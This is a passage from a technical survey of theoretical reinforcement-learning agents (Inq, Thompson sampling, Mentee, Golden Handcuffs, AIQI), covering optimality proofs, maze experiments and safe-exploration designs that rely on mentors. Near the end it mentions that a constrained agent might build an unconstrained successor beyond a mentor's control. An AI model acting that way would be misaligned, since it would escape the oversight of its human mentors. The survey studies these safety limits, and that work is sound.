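The constant gives little idea of how long this takes. With an entropy of 10 bits, a true environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ and η = 1, the bound for two-step expeditions is about 21 million. A step with ρ = 0.01 adds a millionth to the sum, so the bound allows 21 trillion such steps. The bound for 22-step expeditions allows ρ to stay at its cap for about 10¹⁰¹ steps.

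The rest of the proof has three parts:

1. The total exploration probability goes to zero. Expeditions of 100 steps or more can never contribute more than 0.01 in total, because of their caps. That leaves 4,950 combinations of length and starting time, and the probability of each one goes to zero. The same argument works for any cut-off.
2. Every expedition becomes uninformative. The cap for a given length m never changes, so ρ can go to zero only if V_info does. As with KL-KSA, the agent's forecasts for every policy then become accurate over any fixed number of steps.
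3. Inq acts on these forecasts. They make the Bayes-optimal policy nearly optimal, and Inq follows that policy for a whole horizon with a probability that approaches 1.

Cohen and colleagues put the last part into a single inequality. If m steps cover all but a fraction ε of the reward weight, the forecasts are accurate enough, and the exploration probability stays below ε′ during those steps, then

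shortfall of Inq ≤ 4ε + 1/(1 − ε′)ᵐ − 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. If ε′ is 0.0002, Inq's value is within 0.05 of the best possible. Since ε and ε′ can be arbitrarily small, the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.

### Horizons that grow

The proof fixes the number of steps m before taking the limit as time goes to infinity. It therefore requires a bounded horizon, which means that for each ε, a single m must work at every time step. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but the discount 1/t² does not.

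Forecasts can become accurate over every fixed horizon without becoming accurate over a growing one. Suppose the error in a forecast k steps ahead at step t is k/(k + t). For k = 22, the error is about 0.02 at step 1,000 and 0.00002 at step one million. But if an agent's horizon equals its age, then k = t at the horizon, and the error there is always ½.

Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. If they are right, their assumption of a bounded horizon is unavoidable. Catt repeated the suspicion in 2022 but neither proved nor disproved it.

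Inq is also incomputable in general, though it is computable for finite classes of environments. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change to the 2011 argument rules out strong optimality for any computable policy, even a randomized one. Catt leaves open exactly how incomputable Inq is in the general case, but suggests that its stronger guarantee may make it harder to compute than AIXI.

### Three agents compared

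| | BayesExp | Thompson sampling | Inq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of optimality | Weak | In mean; weak is open | Strong |
| Horizon condition | Must grow more slowly than time | None | Must stay bounded |
| Role of information gain | Decides when to explore and which policy to follow | None | Sets the probability of each exploratory action |
| Commitment | Explores for a whole horizon | Follows each draw for a whole horizon | Decides afresh at every step |

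Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper does not prove this. Catt's thesis correctly classifies it as optimal in mean.

Inq's strong optimality implies optimality in mean, so Inq also has sublinear regret wherever the agent can recover from its mistakes. But Inq's guarantee requires a bounded horizon, and few environments count as recoverable under that condition. Many more do when the horizon grows, and Thompson sampling's theorem still applies in that case. Thompson sampling's weaker kind of optimality may therefore give a more useful guarantee about total reward for an agent that becomes more far-sighted with age.

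## 2013–2019: Tests in small simulated worlds

None of these guarantees covers an agent's first few hundred steps. The direct evidence about those steps comes from small simulated worlds, where approximate versions of the agents can run on an ordinary computer. In 2013, Orseau and colleagues ran various toy experiments with KL-KSA and reported that it behaved as they expected. In 2016, John Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIjs*, presented what he believed to be the first empirical comparison of this family of agents. His software runs in a web browser.

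### A maze with one dispenser

The main test world is a 10-by-10 maze. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. One square is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. A step on any other open square gives a reward of −1. The agent senses only which of the four neighbouring squares are walls, so the dispenser looks like any other square until it gives a reward. The best policy is to walk to the dispenser and stay there, which gives an average reward of about 75 per step.

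Aslanides gave the agents one of two models of the maze. In the known-layout model, the agent knows where the walls are and that exactly one open square is a dispenser, and it considers each open square equally likely to be the one. This gives at most 100 candidate environments. In the separate-squares model, the agent has independent beliefs about whether each square is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. He built both models by hand because there are too many possible mazes to list. Even a 6-by-6 grid with only walls and empty squares has 2³⁶ layouts, or about 70 billion.

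The agents also cannot calculate their best policies exactly, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and spends more simulations on the promising ones. Most tests allowed 600 simulations per decision, each looking six steps ahead. But with five actions there are 15,625 sequences of six actions, before counting the different observations that might follow.

Six steps is very short for these agents because, with their discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry only about 6% of the total reward weight. The proofs for BayesExp and Thompson sampling require the agent to commit to a policy for a whole effective horizon, which is 230 steps for ε = 0.1, but the software uses the planning horizon instead.

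### Information and noise

In one test, Aslanides put a source of random observations, like the detuned television, next to the agent's starting square. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, which seek improbable observations, stopped exploring and watched it. KL-KSA, which seeks information gain, ignored the noise and explored the maze. All three agents behaved as the theory predicts.

The agents then explored the maze without the added noise source. The table gives the share of reachable squares that each had visited after 200 steps, as the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs:

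| Agent | Known-layout model | Separate-squares model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square-KSA | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon-KSA | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

KL-KSA came first under both models, but its lead in the first column is weak evidence that seeking information helps. After finding the dispenser, KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered aimlessly onto new squares, while the other two agents stayed on the dispenser because its irregular payouts were the only noise in the maze. At least part of the 11-point lead comes from this wandering. The second column is better evidence because there KL-KSA still had something to learn after finding the dispenser and kept exploring to learn it. It had covered more than 90% of the maze by step 100.

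Shannon-KSA's low score in the second column may be due to the planner. The search method requires the largest utility an agent can receive as an input, but Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit because an observation can be arbitrarily improbable. Aslanides set the limit at 1,000 bits. Too high a limit makes real differences between plans look negligible, and too low a limit lets a single improbable observation outweigh everything else. Square-KSA avoids this problem because its utility is bounded.

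### The Bayes-optimal agent does oddly badly

In this maze the only source of noise is also the only source of reward, so Aslanides wondered whether the noise-seekers might earn more than the Bayes-optimal agent without aiming for reward. They earned far more when all the agents used the same prior, discount factor and planner settings.

This puzzled him because he expected no agent with the same prior to outperform the Bayes-optimal agent. He considered whether the planner might find noise more easily than reward, but giving the Bayes-optimal agent 2,000 simulations per decision changed little. A bug seemed unlikely because the agents' programs differ by a single line. He left the result as an open problem.

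Part of the answer may be that the upper limit does not strictly apply here. A Bayes-optimal agent has the highest expected reward averaged over all possible dispenser locations, but all 50 runs used one maze with the dispenser in one corner, and another agent can do better in a particular maze. The limit also assumes exact planning, and the planner was far from exact. Even an agent that knew the true environment, including the dispenser, earned less on average than the best policy because the planner wasted simulations on plans such as left, right, left, right.

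According to *AIXIjs*, the Bayes-optimal agent earned considerably less with the separate-squares model than with the other model, because it had more to learn and sometimes left the dispenser to look for another. A year later, in 2017, Aslanides and colleagues reported that it did significantly better with the separate-squares model, because it explored more and was less likely to get stuck. Both explanations are plausible, but the basic settings given are the same and the 2017 paper does not mention the reversal, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either result.

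A test of the dogmatic prior gave a clearer result. Aslanides made the Bayes-optimal agent believe that the squares around it were very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points of reward per step forever. By waiting, it would lose only 1 per step. The agent stayed in its corner for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps. BayesExp should eventually do better in this situation. The software includes it, but neither the thesis nor the 2017 paper reports any result for it.

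The thesis also tests an agent that always acts on the simplest environment it has not refuted, much like Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent without the bursts of exploration. When the dispenser gave a reward only some of the time, the agent went to the first square on its list and stayed there for the whole run. After 200 steps without a reward, the probability that this square was the dispenser had fallen to about 10⁻¹²⁰, but the agent never counted the hypothesis as refuted because the probability was not zero. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, the agent moved on after one failure and beat the Bayes-optimal agent. It was partly lucky, since its list began with squares near the start and the dispenser in that maze was one of them.

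### Thompson sampling waits in the wrong place

Thompson sampling did much worse than the Bayes-optimal agent in the standard maze. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser before step 50.

Under the known-layout model, each candidate environment puts the dispenser on a particular square. The agent draws one of these environments, walks to its square and waits there until the next draw, which in the thesis comes after roughly 10 to 15 steps. Most of the wait is wasted, because a real dispenser has only a 0.4% chance of dispensing nothing for four steps in a row. The Bayes-optimal agent can leave as soon as another square looks more promising.

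The planner makes matters worse when the agent draws a dispenser that is further away than it can plan. None of its simulated futures then contains a reward, so it has no reason to walk toward it. A longer planning horizon would help, but the software also uses the horizon as the length of the commitment, so the agent would wait longer on each wrong square. Aslanides remarked that he had accidentally built a maze perfectly suited to thwarting Thompson sampling.

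Giving both agents 600 simulations also favours the Bayes-optimal agent, whose simulations need more computation because it has to keep track of every candidate environment, while Thompson sampling plans with one. When Aslanides and colleagues instead gave each agent 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten steps, the gap narrowed, but Thompson sampling still did worse.

The Thompson-sampling agent did beat Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without a model of the environment. The Q-learning agent in the test took a random action 5% of the time, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. Besides exploring at random, it had the handicap of treating squares with the same surrounding walls as the same place, while the Thompson-sampling agent started with a map.

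### Inq on two grids

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues added Inq to the same software and compared it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They kept most of the earlier settings: one dispenser that gives reward with probability 0.75, 50 runs, 600 simulations, a planning horizon of six steps and a discount factor of 0.99. Under the conventions they followed, reward-seeking agents are measured by average reward per step. They used 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids and set η, which controls how strongly Inq responds to information, to 1.

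On the small grid, Inq performed about as well as both rivals. On the large one it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling.

They again attribute this to how far the planner can look ahead. When the Thompson-sampling agent draws a dispenser it cannot reach within its planning horizon, it moves at random. BayesExp and Inq always have an incentive to visit the nearest unexplored squares, because those squares offer information. On a larger grid, the Thompson-sampling agent draws dispensers beyond its horizon more often. From a corner with no walls in the way, an agent can reach 28 squares within six steps, counting its own, which is 28% of the small grid and 7% of the large one.

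This explains the result well, but it also limits what we can conclude about Thompson sampling. An agent that could plan across the whole grid would walk to the distant square and pass many unvisited squares on the way. The test therefore shows that seeking information works better than Thompson sampling with a short-sighted planner. That is useful because any real planner is short-sighted in some way, but it has little to do with asymptotic optimality.

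The approximate Inq also differs from the agent in the theorem, which considers expeditions of every length. With a planning horizon of six steps, the approximate Inq considers 21 expeditions at each step, none longer than six steps. The caps on their probabilities allow it to explore at most six times in seven. To complete a six-step expedition, it must choose that expedition six times in a row, and the chance of this is at most about 1 in 256 trillion. The proof relies on such completions, but they play essentially no part in a test of this size.

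Cohen and colleagues conclude that they have confirmed inquisitiveness as a practical and effective exploration strategy for Bayesian agents with manageable model classes. "Workable" would be safer than "effective", because they did not test the plain Bayes-optimal agent. Under the known-layout model, that agent also keeps moving to new squares until it finds the dispenser, since each failure makes the remaining squares more likely to contain it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the extra exploration by Inq or BayesExp earned any additional reward. Catt, who ran the experiments, later wrote that Inq could outperform other known asymptotically optimal agents. Inq did outperform Thompson sampling on the large grid, but it did not outperform BayesExp.

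### Too little to learn

These tests cannot check the theorems, mainly because the agents run out of things to learn. The dispenser is equally likely to be in any of 100 squares, so the prior has an entropy of 6.6 bits. The first payout identifies the dispenser and brings the entropy to zero. From then on, BayesExp never passes its exploration threshold, Inq explores with probability zero, and Thompson sampling draws the true environment every time. All three behave exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent, so the maze cannot test the difference between weak and strong optimality, which lies in how an agent handles exploration that never ends.

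The maze also gives the Bayes-optimal agent little opportunity to fail in the way Orseau described. His good enough effect requires a decent reward that the agent would have to give up to explore, but with a single dispenser the agent has nothing to give up until it finds that dispenser. The closest example is a picture in the 2017 paper of a 20-by-20 maze with several dispensers, where the Bayes-optimal agent has explored much of the maze and settled at a poor dispenser without finding a better one near the top. Aslanides and colleagues use it to illustrate the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Running BayesExp or Inq many times in that maze would have tested whether their extra exploration helps avoid this failure, but the published comparisons used one dispenser.

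Aslanides built the software to make AIXI and its relatives more accessible and to demonstrate some of their properties, so none of this counts against it. A 200-step run took around ten seconds on a desktop computer of the time, with the planner using well over 99% of the computation. The results, however, are now seven to ten years old, and they come from agents that planned at most six steps ahead.

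The mazes in these comparisons also had no traps, so an agent could leave any square it had entered. The only later test seems to be in Catt's 2022 thesis, where he ran agents 20 times in a 10-by-10 grid with traps. The asymptotically optimal agents often fell in.

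## 2020–2026: Dangerous environments and weaker guarantees

An agent stuck in the worst possible state counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out in 2011 and thought it was an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where mistakes can't be undone. They added that the PAC algorithms then popular for finite Markov decision processes had the same problem.

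*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent that is optimal in the limit in every computable environment ends up either "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1. The definition of asymptotic optimality therefore comes close to requiring this outcome, rather than just permitting it.

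### Trying everything

Suppose an agent earns a reward of ½ per step in a control room with a red button. Each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise does nothing, so the best policy is never to press it.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent presses the button n times, survives, and then never presses it again. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until press n + 1, after which every reward is 1. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it stops pressing in both. In the second environment it keeps earning ½ when it could earn 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore keep pressing for as long as it exists and can reach the button. Its chance of surviving 100 presses is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

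The general version, the "Try Everything" lemma, covers plans of any length. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable m-step plan from that situation infinitely often. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. For example, if the agent must complete the first four steps of a five-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from a possible heaven, and it cannot avoid that action forever.

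The No Heaven assumption says that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. An agent that already expects almost the maximum reward forever has nothing to gain from a speculative heaven, so the argument does not apply to it. The assumption still allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as these rewards do not fill nearly all of its effective horizon.

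### What counts as destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that nothing the agent does affects what it observes. They also suggest a formal definition based on whether a particular human, reading the history at a terminal, would say that the agent seemed destroyed. The theorem holds for any event, so the choice of definition does not matter.

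The theorem needs a definition of when an event remains possible. An event is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable policy, a situation that a program can recognise, a number of steps k and a fixed probability ε > 0 such that the situation recurs forever and following the policy for k steps from there causes the event with probability at least ε. The theorem then follows from the lemma. If the event is accessible infinitely often, the agent carries out the dangerous policy infinitely often. Each attempt leaves it at most a 1 − ε chance of avoiding the event, so its chance of avoiding the event forever is zero. Otherwise, the event must at some point have become inaccessible, and an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction is incapacitated in the theorem's sense.

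The word "incapacitated" is used because a person or an autopilot that can't destroy itself has usually lost much of its ordinary ability too. Psychiatric hospitals, for example, restrict pens to prevent self-harm. But the formal condition is much broader than the word. If someone permanently covers the red button with steel, the agent counts as incapacitated, though it has lost nothing of value. The condition also covers dangers that fade. If the chance of destruction starts at 1% and halves with every press, the agent has at least a 98% chance of surviving infinitely many presses. A surviving agent still counts as incapacitated, because the chance of destruction eventually falls below any fixed ε > 0. "Destroyed, or eventually out of danger" would describe this second case better.

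### How far the theorem reaches

The result is slightly narrower for weakly optimal agents, covering only situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time in the long run. If the control room opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent may ignore the button forever, because the resulting errors contribute nothing to the long-run average.

There is no corresponding theorem for optimality in mean. The argument still seems to work when the room opens at fixed dates, however rare. If an agent has a positive probability of giving up the button for good, its expected gap in the environment with the hidden heaven would stay above some fixed level at those dates.

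The known agents do not benefit from these exceptions. According to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all satisfy the lemma, even when the true environment contains a heaven. Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in forgiving environments fall into traps when the environment has them. The new result is more surprising because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

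Like the guarantee it is used to criticise, the theorem does not bound how long its result takes to occur. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so an agent that was certain no button leads to heaven would not have to press the button.

In light of the theorem, the paper calls AIXI's failure to keep exploring reasonable behaviour, though it is a defect by the standard of asymptotic optimality. AIXI settles for a reward that is good enough, and one of the three researchers made the same decision as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. In a small example from the paper, a Bayes-optimal agent has reason to test an uncertain action at the start, but not again once a test at step 100 has failed.

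### Traps and the knowledge-seeking agent

This seems to contradict the 2013 result of Orseau and colleagues that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. The 2020 theorem doesn't apply to KL-KSA directly, since KL-KSA doesn't seek reward, but it does apply to BayesExp and Inq, which both explore by following KL-KSA's policy.

The two results are consistent because KL-KSA only postpones entering a suspected trap, as with the door in the building with five rooms. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.999 to a door being a trap, opening it is worth 0.0114 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step reduces that value by a tenth, or 0.0011 bits. The agent opens the door once everything else it could learn is worth less than 0.0011 bits in total.

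It will reach that point because the information available to KL-KSA goes to zero with probability 1. That could not happen if a door worth 0.0114 bits stayed within reach but unopened forever.

More evidence that the door is a trap would lower the value of opening it and lengthen the wait. But an agent with a universal prior never becomes certain, because it always gives some weight to an environment in which the door has just become harmless. It therefore can't give up the door for good, just as it can't stop leaving in Orseau's counterexample. KL-KSA avoids the traps it believes in only while it has something better to learn, and in the limit it runs out of better things to learn. An agent with good reason to rule out all environments in which the door is harmless could stay away for good.

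### Mentee: asking someone else to explore

Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that safe exploration researchers need a different goal, and they propose one. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose.

Mentee has two sets of beliefs, one about the environment and one about the mentor's policy, and it updates the second only when the mentor acts. Its probability of deferring to the mentor is a sum over stretches of mentoring of every length m, and over the k = 0, …, m − 1 steps ago at which the stretch could have begun. Each stretch contributes

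1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × V_info},

where V_info is the information, about both the environment and the mentor, that Mentee expected from m steps of mentoring when the stretch began. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The formula is almost the same as Inq's, but Inq values the most informative plan it can find, whereas Mentee values only what it would learn by watching the mentor.

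With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value is, in the limit, at least the mentor's. The proof again relies on the total information to be gained being finite, so the priors over environments and mentors must have finite entropy and include the true ones, and the effective horizon must stay bounded. When there is little left to learn from the mentor, Mentee's forecasts are accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own, and it always chooses a policy it rates at least as highly as the mentor's. Unlike a pure imitator, Mentee can end up doing better than the mentor.

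Mentee gives up any assurance about actions that the mentor never tries. If the mentor always avoids the red button, Mentee may remain wrong forever about what the button does, and the guarantee does not require it to find out.

The paper claims only that Mentee's exploration is safe, provided the mentor is careful. It acknowledges that exploitation could still lead to disaster if Mentee generalises badly. The theorem also has a familiar loophole, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has fallen into a trap, the mentor could do no better from there, so Mentee still meets the guarantee.

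The paper tests Mentee in the *AIXIjs* software, apparently in the same experiment with traps that Catt later included in his thesis. The world is a 10-by-10 grid with dispensers at least five moves from the start. Each dispenser gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. A fifth of the squares are traps that give a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on only 6.7% of steps. Other random seeds gave similar results.

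The comparison is uneven, since only Mentee had access to someone with a map of the traps. It shows that a little advice from an informed but aimless mentor helps a lot, not that Mentee explores more cleverly than the other agents. The comparison also leaves out the plain Bayes-optimal agent. All the agents started with a prior under which each square was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Because a trap meant −30 forever and a dispenser gave an average of only 0.75 per step, a Bayes-optimal agent would probably have avoided unknown squares, and so might have survived with a reward of about zero.

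### Golden Handcuffs

Mentee has no protection against its own mistakes when it exploits. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to add this protection by making an agent pessimistic about anything new. They start from AIXI. AIXI may stop exploring, but its prior can steer it into traps as well as away from them.

Their agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose. This resembles the exception in the 2020 theorem, where an agent close to heaven has no reason to try everything.

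If the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L forever from now on, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − p(L + 1).

With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 is enough to bring this down to −1. Whenever the best value the agent can expect is −1 or lower, one of its mentors chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random for exploration, with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t, for a stretch that grows slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, that works out roughly as follows:

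| Step | Chance of starting a stretch | Length of stretch | Share of time on exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| one million | 1% | 23 steps | 19% |
| one billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | 3% |
| one trillion | 0.01% | 46 steps | 0.5% |

The safety guarantee covers events that a short program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether event E has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent's own reward-maximising policy never brings about E before a mentor has done so. This is because a universal prior gives noticeable weight to any simple rule, including "everything goes well until E first happens, and then the reward is −L forever". Good experience before E happens is not evidence against this rule. If E is a catastrophe that no mentor would ever cause, the agent won't cause it either.

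For performance, they prove that the agent does at least as well as the best of the mentors it consults often enough, at all but a vanishing share of steps. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any positive ε. They call this sublinear regret, but in Ma and Lee's weaker sense, which measures regret from the situation the agent has reached. Unlike the theorem about Mentee, this result gives an explicit bound for finite times.

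That bound shows how much the safety requirement weakens the performance guarantee. Take L = 999, a single mentor, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true environment with a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰. The expected number of steps on which the agent calls in the mentor out of pessimism is modest, at most about 138,000. But the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall exceeds the trivial bound of T until T reaches about 2 × 10²³. And L = 999 protects only against events for which K(E) + C is less than ten bits, and there are hardly any of those. Each additional bit doubles the L required and quadruples the main term of the shortfall bound, so the T needed to beat the trivial bound grows by a factor of about 64. These are upper limits and the real agent could be far quicker, but the two theorems guarantee very little at the same time.

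The agent also has limitations unrelated to how loose its bound is. It cannot tell good novelties from bad ones, so the handcuffs may rule out outcomes that take more skill than any mentor has, along with catastrophes. The agent is incomputable. It might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge these limitations and report no experiments. They also discuss a 2025 method by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell that keeps a reward-seeker close to a demonstrated human policy at all times. The handcuffed agent is freer, since it maximises reward without restriction except when a mentor is in charge.

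### Random exploration without a model

These agents give up optimality for safety. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, describes an agent, AIQI, that keeps optimality but has no beliefs about environments. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to predict its own future reward directly from the history and a proposed action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

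AIQI is strongly optimal up to any chosen tolerance ε. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001. The agent must also predict rewards at least 66 steps ahead, in increments of at most 0.001.

The proof relies on every action always having a nonzero probability of being taken. On-policy convergence ensures that AIQI's predictions become accurate for its own behaviour. Since that behaviour includes every possible course of action with some small probability, the predictions can't stay badly wrong about any of them. If no single change of action would then help much, a chain of such steps shows that no policy is much better. The probabilities are so small that, with two actions and the settings above, the argument takes effect only when the predictions are within about 10⁻¹²⁹ of the truth.

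The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the mixture includes the correct predictor of AIQI's rewards. Those rewards depend on what AIQI does, which depends on its predictions, so the assumption is circular. Theorists can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including ones that use the device. The discount must also be geometric or steeper.

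AIQI also does not learn well from another agent's experience. Suppose a two-step task gives a reward of 1 for choosing action A twice, 0 for starting with A and then switching, and 0.2 for starting with B. If AIQI observes a policy that follows a first A with a second only 10% of the time, it values starting with A at about 0.1, which is the value of A under that policy, and chooses B. A Bayes-optimal agent in the same position would do as well as possible whenever Hutter's self-optimising theorem applies.

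Because it does no planning, an approximation of AIQI learned faster per second of computing time than an approximation of AIXI in tests on biased rock-paper-scissors, simplified poker and a 4-by-4 grid. The AIXI approximation can play optimally when given far more computation. Exploration does no lasting harm in any of the three games.

The theorem still holds in a dangerous environment, but AIQI's method would be about the worst available there because its exploration rate never falls. If one of two actions is always fatal, an agent that knows this but still acts at random on one step in a thousand has a 0.7% chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

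Kim and Lee use the same technique to modify an earlier agent, Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts both the environment and its own future actions, and chooses the action with the highest value, assuming it will then behave as predicted. Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Kim and Lee report that Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected that the proof rests on unjustified assumptions. One of these, "off-policy sensibility", concerns what the agent predicts after actions it does not take, which its experience does not correct. Kim and Lee add random exploration so that the agent tries every action. This removes the need for the assumption, but they prove only optimality up to a tolerance, which is a weaker guarantee. The agent's own policy must still be among those it considers possible.

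### Is knowledge-seeking necessary?

AIQI shows that an agent can come within any fixed distance of the optimum by exploring without considering what it will learn. Thompson sampling was already known to achieve optimality in mean without calculating information gain. The agent in Golden Handcuffs also explores on a fixed schedule. So some guarantees of this kind do not require knowledge-seeking.

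Knowledge-seeking exploration seems to matter most for strong optimality with no tolerance, because exploration that declines on a fixed schedule can miss rare opportunities. If a button pays only at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, an agent that explores with probability t^(−1/3) at step t has about a 60% chance of never pressing it at any of those steps, even though that probability falls much more slowly than 1/t. Golden Handcuffs can use a schedule because its guarantee ignores a vanishing share of steps. Inq's guarantee makes no such exception, and Inq uses information gain to identify the steps that matter. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe information-based strategies as among the only known ways of learning general environments, but nobody has proved that strong optimality requires them. Kim and Lee leave a knowledge-seeking version of AIQI to future work.

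These agents would be dangerous even without knowledge-seeking. The Try Everything lemma holds however an agent explores, so a strongly optimal agent that ignored information altogether would be just as certain to press the red button. Mentee also uses information gain, but only to decide when to ask for help.
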